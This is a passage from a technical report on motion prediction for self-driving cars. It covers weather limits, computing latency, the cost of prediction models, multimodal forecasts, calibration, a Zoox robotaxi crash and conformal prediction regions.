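Driving slower helps whatever the cause of the uncertainty. With the friction values above, a car that can stop within 28 m from 50 km/h on a dry road would have to slow to about 37 km/h on snow and 23 km/h on ice to stop in the same distance. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects low grip. Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow by then, and it also trains its system in simulation and on closed courses. It has not published figures on how well the system predicts other vehicles in these conditions.

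Slowing down is sometimes not enough on a flooded road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected water that might be impassable, but drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo driving systems with this defect and warns that entering such water can cause a loss of control. The same day, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict operation at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

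Such restrictions are part of a system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may drive. They avoid the prediction problem instead of solving it, and they depend on a good weather forecast. On 18 November 2026, Waymo suspended its Bay Area service because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). By then, several of its cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Waymo paused the service before the next storm, from 4 a.m. on 23 November. Its reasons were forecasts of severe storms, exceptionally high tides and official safety warnings (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

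Snow is a newer test for Waymo, which opened its Denver service on 1 September 2026 with dozens of cars. Prentzel (2026) reported in *The Colorado Sun* that the cars carry lidar, radar and 13 cameras, with improved cleaning equipment for snow. Denver gets about 56 inches (1.4 m) of snow a year, compared with under five inches in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, the company did not say whether its cars would drive in snow. It had also had little chance to practise there, because its earlier test cars arrived before what Metzger, in *Westword*, called the city's hottest and driest winter in nearly a century.

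Detroit may provide a clearer comparison between sensor choices. Waymo began testing there without drivers in October 2026, according to *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit* (Kast and Grainer, 2026). Tesla is also bringing its camera-only robotaxis to the area, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). A camera-only car costs less, but it has no radar to fall back on when snow or fog hides the vehicles ahead. Heating and cleaning can clear a lens, but they don't remove fog from the air.

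American operators largely decide for themselves when the weather is too bad to drive. In the European Union, according to TNW, weather limits are part of the type approval that an automated driving system needs under Regulation 2022/1426. When the car reaches the limits of its approved conditions, it must bring itself to a low-risk state, such as a safe stop. Waymo will come under these rules in Munich, where it plans to start a service in late 2027.

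## Computing cost and the time available

At ordinary speeds, an automated car's computer has little time to spare. Roughly every tenth of a second, it takes new sensor readings, updates its tracks of surrounding vehicles, predicts their paths and plans its own. At 40 mph (64 km/h), the car travels 1.8 m in that time. Slowing down for snow or fog gives the computer more time for each metre of road.

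### The time budget

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper on a large driving model from NVIDIA, gives 100 ms as the usual limit from sensor input to planned path. Only part of this time is available for prediction. If detection and tracking took 50 ms and planning 20 ms, for example, 30 ms would remain.

Latency, the time from a sensor reading to the plan that uses it, can be longer than the interval between updates. The detector can start on new readings while the planner is still working on old ones, so a car can produce ten plans a second even if each takes 0.2 s. But if another driver brakes just after a reading, the next reading, 0.1 s later, is the first to show it, and the software then takes 0.2 s to respond. At 40 mph, the ego vehicle travels 5.4 m in those 0.3 s.

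The software can correct for much of a known computing delay, as it can for late sensor readings. For a computing delay, it skips the part of the forecast that has already passed, but the forecast still omits anything that happened during the delay. If the car ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just after the reading, then after 0.1 s its position differs from a constant-velocity forecast by only 3 cm, but its speed is already 0.6 m/s lower. Even if the driver then holds that speed, the forecast is 3.6 m too far ahead at six seconds. If the delay is 0.3 s and the car brakes throughout it, the error grows to about 10.5 m.

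### What makes prediction expensive

Most current predictors are transformers, which compare pairs of elements in a step called attention. Their computing cost depends largely on the number of pairs. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Motion Prediction via Heterogeneous Polyline Transformer with Relative Pose Encoding*, allow for 64 agents, 40 traffic-light positions and 1,024 pieces of map, each up to 20 m long. If all 1,128 elements attended to one another, each layer would process about 1.27 million pairs.

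Pairs of map pieces make up 82% of that total, so map detail requires more computation than traffic does. Cutting the map into pieces half as long would multiply the number of pairs by 3.6, while doubling the number of agents would add only 12%.

The pairs also take up memory. *SIMPL* (2024), a deliberately simple predictor, stores 128 numbers for each pair to describe how the two elements lie relative to each other. For 1,128 elements, that would come to 163 million numbers, or about 650 MB at the usual 32 bits each.

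The computation needed for a longer prediction horizon depends on how the network produces a path. SIMPL outputs a smooth curve with eight control points, so it represents six seconds of motion with 16 numbers instead of 120 coordinates. Yao uses polynomials for lanes and past tracks as well as predicted paths, and found that this reduced computation while accuracy stayed close to the best published results. Other predictors generate a path step by step. Each step depends on the one before, so the running time grows with the horizon, and every extra candidate path adds a full set of steps.

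Joint prediction can add further computing time. Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, compared several ways of forecasting a whole scene on one NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU). The first predicts each agent separately and then looks for the most probable combinations. With six paths each, 25 agents have about 3 × 10¹⁹ combinations, so the software adds one agent at a time and keeps only the best partial combinations. The second trains the network to output six complete scenes directly. The third, a generative model, draws a random sample representing one way the scene could unfold, decodes it into paths, and repeats this for each future.

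| Method | Average time | Estimated time with 50 agents | Final error, best of six scenes | Collision rate in predicted scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, then combined | 31.6 ms | 49 ms | 2.46 m | 0.94% |
| Joint training, same network | 16.3 ms | 17 ms | 2.52 m | 0.93% |
| Joint training, larger output stage | 19.5 ms | 20 ms | 2.20 m | 0.85% |
| Generative model (most accurate version) | 22.7 ms | 27 ms | 2.01 m | 1.53% |

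The estimates for 50 agents come from formulas that Konstantinidis and colleagues fitted to their timings. For the first method, the time in milliseconds is

$$T = 11.2 + 0.684\,N_a + 0.0375\,N_l,$$

where Nₐ is the number of agents and Nₗ the number of lane pieces. The average times imply a typical scene of about 25 agents and 90 lane pieces, and the estimates keep the 90 lane pieces. The jointly trained networks hardly slowed down with more agents, probably because a small network leaves much of the GPU idle. Joint prediction therefore need not be slow if the network learns it in training. Most of the extra time in the first method went on combining forecasts afterwards.

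### Sharing work between agents and updates

An agent-centric predictor runs its network once for each agent whose path it predicts, using coordinates centered on that agent and aligned with its heading. A left turn then looks the same wherever it happens, which makes it easier to learn. But with 64 agents, the software processes much the same lanes 64 times. Using one coordinate system for the whole scene avoids this repetition, but the network then has to learn the same left turn at many positions and angles.

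Zhang and colleagues compared the accuracy of different coordinate systems on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The minimum final displacement error (minFDE) over six predicted paths was 1.69 m with one shared coordinate system and 1.16 m with agent-centric coordinates. Their system, HPTR, uses relative coordinates and reached 1.15 m.

With relative coordinates, each element has a local description, such as a lane piece 8 m long that bends slightly to the right. A separate set of numbers describes where it lies relative to another element. SIMPL uses five:

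$$r_{ij} = (\sin\alpha,\ \cos\alpha,\ \sin\beta,\ \cos\beta,\ d).$$

α is the difference in heading between the two elements, β is the angle between one element's heading and the line joining the two, and d is the distance between them. None of these changes if the whole scene shifts or rotates, so the software can encode a lane once, use the result for every agent, and keep it for the next update.

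Zhang and colleagues timed the agent-centric network and HPTR on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. The agent-centric network took 140 ms for 48 agents and ran out of memory beyond that. HPTR took 37 ms for 64 agents when it reused the encoded map. They simulated this reuse by running the same scene 100 times and encoding the map only the first time. A moving car would save somewhat less time because it would have to encode new road as it came into range.

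QCNet, also from 2023, extended relative coordinates to time. According to *QCNeXt* (2023), which presents QCNet's successor, each element has a local coordinate system in both space and time. The encoding of a car's state one second ago therefore stays valid, and an update mainly has to encode the newest readings. Xu, Yang and colleagues note that agent-centric methods re-centre the scene at every update. These methods therefore cannot reuse earlier results this way.

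QCNet also splits attention into separate stages that relate each agent to its own past, to the map and to the other agents. With 64 agents, 50 past positions for each and 1,024 map pieces, the split reduces the number of pairs to compare from 17.8 million to 4.7 million, including pairs of map pieces. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) builds on QCNet's encoder, and *V2X-RECT* (2025) extends the approach to vehicles that share observations by radio.

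Relative coordinates still require a calculation for each pair. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Equivariant Transformer for Self-Driving Agent Modeling*, found a cheaper way to do it. It relies on identities such as

$$\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert^2 = \lVert p_i \rVert^2 + \lVert p_j \rVert^2 - 2\,p_i \cdot p_j.$$

The right-hand side is the product of two short lists of numbers, one depending only on element i and the other only on element j. Standard attention already multiplies such lists for every pair, and engineers have heavily optimised that operation. Each element therefore needs only a few extra numbers, and the software needs no table of relative positions. The DriveGATr system uses a more general algebra that also covers headings. The number of pairs still grows with the square of the number of elements, but each pair takes much less computation.

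### Doing less work per forecast

Limiting attention to nearby elements reduces the number of pairs a model has to process. In HPTR, each map piece attends to its 36 nearest neighbours instead of all 1,024 map pieces. Each agent attends to at most 144 elements, and each candidate path to at most 360.

Predictions get worse when each agent can attend to too few pieces of the map. Xu, Chen and colleagues tested DriveGATr on simulated traffic and measured the average error of the closest of 32 simulated futures. The error was 1.58 m when each agent attended to four map pieces, 1.53 m with eight and 1.42 m with the whole map.

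A limit based on distance should also depend on speed. Two cars approaching each other, each at 40 mph, close a gap of 100 m in 2.8 s, so a fixed radius of 100 m can exclude an oncoming car that will arrive well within a six-second horizon. In *DARRMS*, Alcorn and Hammad (2026) propose a radius that varies with risk and uncertainty. It averaged 90.3 m in their simulations, compared with a fixed radius of 100 m. The simulations had only four vehicles, so they provide little evidence about dense traffic, where reducing computation would matter most.

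Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026), in *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling*, use the previous forecast to choose which parts of the scene to examine. Their predictor, SEAM, collects the lanes and road users within 30 m of the end point of each of the six candidate paths in an agent's previous forecast. A small network encodes these areas, and a larger one encodes the agent's present surroundings. SEAM then produces the new paths in one pass, without the repeated corrections that slower predictors use. Extending the radius from 30 to 45 m did not help, and reducing it to 10 m raised minFDE by only 2 cm. SEAM still re-centres the scene on each agent, so its speed comes from its light network and its use of earlier forecasts.

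Lower numerical precision also saves time. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the data the processor has to move. This cut HPTR's time for 64 agents from 37 to 25 ms without affecting accuracy.

Another method, distillation, trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, so that only the small one has to run in the car. Dai and colleagues see it as a way to make predictors based on large language models fast enough for driving. A distilled network can have a low average error and still make mistakes in rare situations, so it needs separate tests on those.

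### Latencies measured on the same hardware

Running times depend on the processor, the software and the number of agents, so a fair comparison must keep all three the same. Prutsch and colleagues timed several predictors on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre GPU. The table gives the time for one update when the GPU processes 1, 32 or 64 Argoverse 2 scenes together, with one target agent in each.

| Predictor | 1 scene | 32 scenes | 64 scenes | Brier minimum FDE |
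|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 118 ms | 680 ms | not given | 1.91 |
| RealMotion | 24 ms | 88 ms | 150 ms | 1.93 |
| DeMo | 39 ms | 83 ms | 142 ms | 1.84 |
| SEAM | 28 ms | 50 ms | 74 ms | 1.84 |

SEAM took only 2.6 times as long to process 64 scenes as to process one. With 64 scenes, it matched DeMo's Brier score in about half the time, but DeMo's top-ranked path was more accurate, with a final error of 3.74 m compared with SEAM's 3.95 m.

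The test is unfavourable to QCNet because the model had to encode 32 different scenes. On the road, 32 agents would share one scene, which QCNet would encode only once. Even for a single scene, QCNet took more than four times as long as SEAM. QCNet's output stage generates each path in segments and then refines it.

SEAM averaged 38 ms on the V100 when it predicted all the required agents in a scene together. *SHARP* (2026) presents another predictor that reuses earlier results and reports 30 ms for the same kind of task on an RTX 3090. These times do not show which design is faster, because they were measured on different GPUs.

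A predictor can also miss some deadlines even if its average time is within the limit. In the tests by Konstantinidis and colleagues, combining separate forecasts took 31.6 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 8.6 ms, and the time rose with the number of agents. A predictor like this would be slowest at a crowded junction. In a car, it may also have to share its processor with the detection software, and these laboratory timings don't account for that sharing.

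### Waymo's scaling study

A larger network can often predict more accurately but takes longer to run. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines how large a predictor should be. The study used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, almost 800 times as much as in the public Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It divided these recordings into 541 million overlapping examples, each with 5 s of history and 11 s of future. The network predicts the movements of eight agents together in 22 half-second steps, choosing each movement from a fixed set.

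Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 versions with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used seven budgets of training computation. With a fixed budget, a larger network gets through fewer examples. A very small network lacks the capacity to make use of its many examples, and a very large one sees too few, so the best size lies in between. They found that size for each budget and fitted curves to the results:

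$$N \propto C^{0.63}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.44}, \qquad L = aC^{b} + L_\infty.$$

C is the training computation, N the best number of parameters, D the best number of examples and L the prediction loss, a measure of error. The exponent b is negative, so as C increases the loss falls along a power law towards the constant L∞. Ten times the computation calls for about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. Baniodeh and colleagues write that model size should grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, referring to the ratio of the exponents.

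The constant L∞ may partly reflect real uncertainty about what drivers will do. It could also result from the limited data, the overlap between examples or the simple description of each scene, so it isn't a proven limit on prediction.

The best motion predictor was about 50 times smaller than the best language model trained with the same amount of computation. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving requires less stored knowledge than language, and that a network needs a great deal of data because most driving is uneventful. A company can therefore spend heavily on data and training and still have a network small enough to run on board a car. However, the best size grows with training computation, and the fitted formula gives about 18 times as many parameters for a hundredfold increase.

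Some of the training data could come from observing other drivers. When Baniodeh and colleagues left the ego vehicle's paths out of training, the network still learned to predict them. Ten miles of other vehicles' observed driving were as useful for training as two to three miles of the safety drivers' own. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, so recordings from other sources might be less useful.

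The size of the dataset may also explain Waymo's choice of coordinates. The study's predictor encodes the whole scene in one coordinate system centred on the ego vehicle, an approach that did poorly in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Xu, Chen and colleagues note that the advantage of coordinates that ignore position and direction shrinks with more data, but only with far more than any public driving dataset contains. Waymo's private dataset may be large enough, though the study did not compare the two approaches.

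Larger training budgets also led to better simulated driving. After a short extra round of training to follow a route, each network drove the ego vehicle in 30 s simulations, choosing a new plan ten times a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as the training budget rose, again along a curve that levels off. A run could fail because of a harmless difference in progress, so the failure count isn't a crash rate. The simulation as described includes no computing delay, so larger networks weren't penalized for running more slowly.

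Baniodeh and colleagues also compared ways of using computation while the car is driving. They drew between 8 and 1,024 sampled futures from each of three networks and grouped them into six candidate paths. When little computation was available, a small network with many samples could compete with a larger one with few. Beyond a certain amount of computation, drawing more samples from the small network improved the predictions little, and the larger network was the better choice.

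Suppose one sample takes 1 unit of computation with a small network and 8 units with a large one. With 64 units, the small network can produce 64 samples and the large one only eight, so the small network may predict better. With 4,096 units, the large network can produce 512 samples, while the small network's predictions may stop improving long before its 4,096th sample. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that a car could adjust its computation to the difficulty of the scene. It would then use fewer samples on an empty road than at a busy junction.

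### Large driving models

Some recent systems use much larger networks that include a language model and plan directly from camera images. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the stages of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. A vision encoder turns the images into vectors, a language model generates a short piece of reasoning, and an action decoder produces steering and acceleration commands. The reasoning takes time because the model generates it one token (a word or part of a word) after another.

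*Alpamayo-R1* reports a total latency of 99 ms, just within the 100 ms limit, on a workstation GPU, the RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell. NVIDIA also installed the model in a test vehicle, which drove through city traffic without human intervention.

*FlashDrive* (2026) describes a method that reduced the latency of Alpamayo 1 from 704 to 155 ms. Generating the reasoning took 50 ms instead of 263 ms. The average error of a single path fell from 1.87 to 1.66 m, but the error of the best of six paths rose from 0.80 to 0.91 m. The original latency of 704 ms is seven times that in *Alpamayo-R1*, although both papers concern the same family of models. Hardware, model version and software can all affect latency, so the speed-up within *FlashDrive* is more informative than a comparison between the two papers.

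General-purpose AI models are far slower. *DrivingBench* (2026) tested several of them on a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while the model was working if a motion command was still running. The median time from a model's previous action to its next motion command was 4.9 s for OpenAI's Astra and 22.2 s for Anthropic's Fable. With Astra, the car had typically moved about 4 m since the camera took the model's latest image. At 40 mph, a car would travel 88 m in 4.9 s.

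Stopping the car to allow more time for computing did not solve the problem, because the Corolla's steering turned the wheels only once the car was rolling. A steering change therefore took about 4.0 s from rest, compared with 1.9 s when the car was already moving.

### When a quicker, rougher forecast is better

Prutsch and colleagues point out that a car at 50 km/h covers about 0.7 m in 50 ms. They argue that a slightly more accurate predictor has no practical benefit if it takes longer to run. This overstates the harm caused by delay in steady traffic, because the planner can allow for the time that has passed. The argument is much stronger when another driver suddenly does something new.

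If the car ahead brakes hard, a predictor that takes 250 ms instead of 50 ms delays the ego vehicle's response by 0.2 s, or 3.6 m at 40 mph. Reducing the average error by a few centimetres cannot make up for that. At the side street, the ego vehicle is standing still and needs a forecast of the approaching car's path over the next several seconds. Another 0.2 s matters little there, so the more accurate forecast is more useful.

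Shorter forecasts can also use rougher methods. If a car is braking at 3 m/s², a constant-velocity forecast is wrong by 0.4 m after half a second, 1.5 m after one second and 13.5 m after three. A simple formula is therefore good enough to check each new reading for an imminent collision, but not to decide whether to pull out. A car can apply the formula to every reading while a slower network updates the longer forecast.

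The software can also give some vehicles more computing time than others. The approaching car at the junction should get more than one that has passed and is driving away. Generative predictors make this easier because, as Konstantinidis and colleagues note, the number of samples can change with the time available.

If the network misses its deadline, the planner can reuse the previous forecast, shifted to the present time. Letting unfinished work pile up is more dangerous, as in the case of the simulated car that dropped frames, lost its tracks and froze. The planner also needs the forecast's age so that it can leave more room when the forecast is late.

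## Several possible futures and how much confidence to give each

Some uncertainty about where another car will go would remain even with more computing time. Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* that a driver's past motion may not be enough to determine what the driver intends.

### Why the average path is wrong

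Suppose a car reaches a T-junction where half of all drivers turn left and half turn right. Some seconds later, each driver is 10 m ahead of the starting point and 12 m to one side. A network that outputs a single path and learns by minimising squared error will predict the mean of the recorded positions, which is 10 m straight ahead, against the far kerb, where no driver goes.

If a car is equally likely to turn left or right, and the two end positions are 24 m apart, training with mean squared error favours a path that ends halfway between them. That path's error is 144 m², compared with 288 m² for always predicting a left turn. Using plain distance instead does not solve the problem. Every point on the line between the two end positions has the same average error, 12 m, so training does not favour either real turn over the points between them.

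### Mixtures of candidate paths

Many predictors avoid this by placing a separate bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around each candidate path. In the form that Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, describe as standard, the probability density of a future y is

$$P(y \mid X, M) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}\left(y_t;\ \hat{y}_{k,t},\ \Sigma_{k,t}\right).$$

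Here pₖ is the probability of candidate k, ŷₖ,ₜ is its predicted position at step t, and Σₖ,ₜ describes how far the car may stray from that position. At the T-junction, two candidates with probability 0.5 each would cover both turns and place almost no probability on the kerb between them.

The probabilities can come from several kinds of evidence. Li and colleagues sort recorded paths into clusters and use each cluster's share of the recordings as its initial probability. Raftari and colleagues multiply each cluster's starting weight by a measure of how well the cluster fits the car's observed motion, and then by a network's estimate from the map and the neighbouring traffic.

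For example, suppose that 70% of drivers go straight and 30% turn, and that the observed braking is three times as common among those who turn. The weights are 0.7 for going straight and 0.9 for turning, so the probability of a turn rises to 56%. If the network, based on the lane markings, assigns 0.8 to the turn and 0.2 to going straight, multiplying the weights by these values raises the probability of a turn to 84%. The network also receives a summary of the car's past motion, so this multiplication may count some evidence twice.

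### Why the probabilities are often poor

A recording shows only what one driver did, not what others might have done in the same place. If training adjusts all the candidate paths to match that one recording, they tend to become nearly identical. The winner-takes-all rule prevents this by correcting only the candidate closest to the recorded path. Wu and colleagues show that this works much like K-means clustering, with each candidate settling at the average of the recorded paths nearest to it.

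This rule keeps the candidates apart, but it can split the probability of one manoeuvre among many of them. Suppose 60% of drivers go straight on and 40% turn. If 12 candidates go straight and four turn, and each group divides its probability equally, each straight candidate gets 5% and each turning one gets 10%. The top-ranked path is then a turn, although most drivers go straight.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect on three predictors. Each predictor output 64 candidates, and software then reduced them to five. The table shows the final error of the best of the five on nuScenes.

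| How to obtain five paths | MTR-e2e | EMP | Wayformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the five most probable | 5.37 m | 4.86 m | 8.29 m |
| Take the most probable, skipping near-duplicates | 4.44 m | 4.40 m | 7.02 m |
| Merge nearby paths into five averages | 2.85 m | 2.53 m | 3.05 m |
| Train the network to output only five | 2.94 m | 2.45 m | 2.98 m |

Poor probabilities only partly explain the large errors in the first row, because even with correct probabilities, the five most probable paths could all be versions of one manoeuvre. A second test gives better evidence of the probabilities' effect, because Wu and colleagues kept all 64 paths and retrained only their probabilities. In the retraining, each recording counted towards every path in proportion to how well that path explained it. The error of Wayformer's five most probable paths fell from 8.29 to 5.70 m.

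The same retraining helped less on Waymo's data, where Wayformer's error fell by 6% and its miss rate rose from 70% to 76%. Merging cut the error there by more than half but also raised the miss rate to 76%, perhaps because an average of several paths can fall between the real ones.

Winner-takes-all training can also leave implausible candidates in the output, because it corrects only the candidate closest to what actually happened. In one scene that Konstantinidis and colleagues examined, one of the six candidates had two cars suddenly driving backwards, and none showed the left turn that one of those cars made.

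Some newer predictors learn directly to rank their candidate paths. *TrajFlow* (2025) adds a separate ranking score, because a higher confidence score does not always mean a more accurate path. *Mode-as-Sequence* generates candidates one at a time so that each can avoid repeating the earlier ones. Generative predictors draw random samples that come without probabilities, so *Heteroscedastic Diffusion for Multi-Agent Trajectory Modeling* (2026) adds a second network that estimates how likely each sampled scene is to be wrong.

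### Separate and joint forecasts

Good probabilities for each car do not guarantee a sensible forecast for the whole scene. Suppose car A on a main road and car B on a slip road will reach the merge at the same time. A goes first in 60% of such cases and B in the other 40%, and the other driver always yields. Separate prediction, as *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines it, multiplies the cars' probabilities as if the two drivers decided independently:

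$$P(Y_A)\,P(Y_B) \quad \text{instead of} \quad P(Y_A, Y_B) = P(Y_A)\,P(Y_B \mid Y_A).$$

| Outcome | Separate forecasts, multiplied | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes first, B yields | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 60% |
| B goes first, A yields | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 40% |
| Both go, and collide | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | 0% |
| Both yield | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% | 0% |

Each car's own forecast is exactly right, but combining the separate forecasts assigns almost half the probability to outcomes that never happen. An automated car behind these cars might brake hard to avoid a collision that won't occur.

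In ordinary traffic, the difference between joint and separate forecasts is usually smaller because most pairs of cars do not compete for the same space. In the comparison by Konstantinidis and colleagues, scenes predicted by the best jointly trained network had only about a tenth fewer collisions than scenes made by recombining separate forecasts.

In *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, Wang (2026) tested whether joint forecasts affect what an automated car does. Wang removed the link between the ego vehicle's path and the surrounding traffic but kept every path and every agent's probabilities the same, so all the error scores for individual agents stayed the same too. Across 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenes and 12 trained networks, a simple planner changed its choice in 3.0% of cases, or 8.1% with a setting that made it rely more heavily on the link.

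The experiment did not show that the link led to better choices. It may understate the value of joint prediction, because the recorded traffic could not react to the ego vehicle and the small network's predicted scenes were often nearly identical.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. Of all the cars to which it gives a 70% chance of going straight on, about 70% should do so. Suppose engineers check 400 forecasts:

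| Stated probability | Forecasts | Times it happened | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 52 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 63 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 156 | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts, is (100 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.07 + 200 × 0.12)/400 ≈ 0.08. The predictor is overconfident at the highest probabilities, where events it assigns a 90% probability happen only 78% of the time.

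One remedy is to adjust the probabilities after training, which *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) calls post-hoc calibration. Here, the software could output 0.78 wherever the network gives 0.9. Engineers should test the correction on new recordings, because it will look good on the data used to fit it.

A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If 70% of cars at a junction go straight on, a predictor that gives every car a 70% chance of doing so is perfectly calibrated, even though it ignores whether the car is braking. The logarithmic score depends on both calibration and informativeness. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. If the true chance of going straight is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.61 on average and a forecast of 99% scores 1.39. *DD-MDN* (2026) uses this kind of score to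 train a predictor of people's movements, so that it learns how uncertain to be as well as where people will go.

### The Zoox crash of April 2025

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the defect, which could occur when a Zoox vehicle was travelling above 40 mph (64 km/h) and another vehicle crept towards its lane from a driveway at right angles, then stopped. The software might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle would enter the lane. It might then plan a path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time.

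In a public statement quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, Zoox said that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The car stopped in the shoulder lane instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid hitting it. The statement describes the car as "quickly approaching", whereas the recall report describes vehicles that edge forward. No one was hurt, and both vehicles had only minor damage.

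Overconfidence is a separate fault from ranking the wrong path first. Suppose 60% of cars creeping forward like this enter the lane and 40% stop. A forecast of 60% and 40% ranks the wrong path first in four cases out of ten, but it is calibrated and gives the planner reason to allow for a stop. A forecast of 98% and 2% ranks the same path first and is wrong equally often, but it gives the planner reason to choose a manoeuvre that is safe only if the other car keeps moving.

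This fault barely changes the usual error scores. If the other car stops and one candidate path predicted the stop accurately, minFDE is close to zero for both forecasts. The Brier version adds a penalty of 0.36 for the first forecast and 0.96 for the second, a difference equivalent to only 0.6 m of position error.

Zoox did not publish the probabilities its software gave. One crash would not be enough to show that they were miscalibrated, since even a well-calibrated 98% forecast is wrong once in 50 cases on average. The company based its finding on simulation and further analysis. It paused all driverless operation after the crash, then resumed on 10 April in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph. By 17 April it had updated all 270 affected vehicles, but it did not explain how the update changed the predictions.

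### Split conformal prediction

Probabilities for a few candidate paths do not show how far a car may end up from all of them. Split conformal prediction adds a region around a forecast, sized so that it contains the true position with a chosen frequency. It works with any predictor and does not require retraining. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the general procedure. For 95% coverage with 99 recordings, it works as follows:

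1. Set aside 99 recordings that played no part in training.
2. Run the predictor on each one and measure its error, such as the distance between the predicted and true positions after 6 s.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and calculate the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of errors, α is the accepted miss rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Here, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.
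4. Use the 95th smallest error as the radius of a circle around each new predicted position.

If the 95th smallest error is 6.2 m, every new forecast gets a circle with a radius of 6.2 m.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the short proof. Suppose the new case and the 99 recordings are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This holds whatever the shape of the error distribution and however good or bad the predictor is. With fewer than 19 recordings, however, the required rank exceeds the number of recorded errors, so the method cannot give a finite region at 95%.

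A poor predictor produces a large circle. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applied the method to constant-velocity forecasts on nuScenes. For 90% coverage after 6 s, the circle had a radius of 24 m and an area of about 1,800 m².

To cover a whole path, the method can use the largest error anywhere along it, as in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025). Calculating a separate 95% circle for each of 12 moments would guarantee only 40% coverage of complete paths, because the 5% of misses at each moment could all fall on different paths.

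The 95% coverage is an average over all situations, so a predictor could reach 99% on straight roads and 75% in turns. It is also an average over the different samples of recordings that engineers could use to set the radius, so a particular sample may give lower coverage. In the nuScenes test, each trial used 1,000 recordings to set the radius. Mean coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the trials reached the 90% target. Raising the radius to between 26 and 27 m brought almost all trials above the target.

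### What can void the guarantee

The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, for example when engineers set the radius using recordings from dry roads and the car then drives in snow. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, road visibility and social norms among the possible causes of such shifts.

In the nuScenes test, a radius based on cars going straight gave 67% coverage for turning cars instead of 90%. Restoring coverage took a radius of 30 to 37 m instead of 20 m, and the correction worked only because the researchers specified in advance how large a change to allow for. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors, but that result is for a constant-velocity model, which learns no local habits. A trained network might transfer less well.

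The ego vehicle's own behaviour can also void the guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not if the car accelerated. Recordings made with the slow car do not represent what happens when it accelerates. The problem is circular, since the size of the region affects the car's plan, the plan affects how others move, and their movements determine how large the region should be. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this an endogenous distribution shift.

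Other people may change their paths when a vehicle changes its plan, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the plan in small steps. They start with a radius known to be safe, collect new data under each plan, and add a margin for how much the next change could alter those paths. They tested this on a simulated car and pedestrian and on a quadcopter. In traffic, the hard part would be finding a trustworthy limit on how strongly drivers react.

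### Regions that change with the situation

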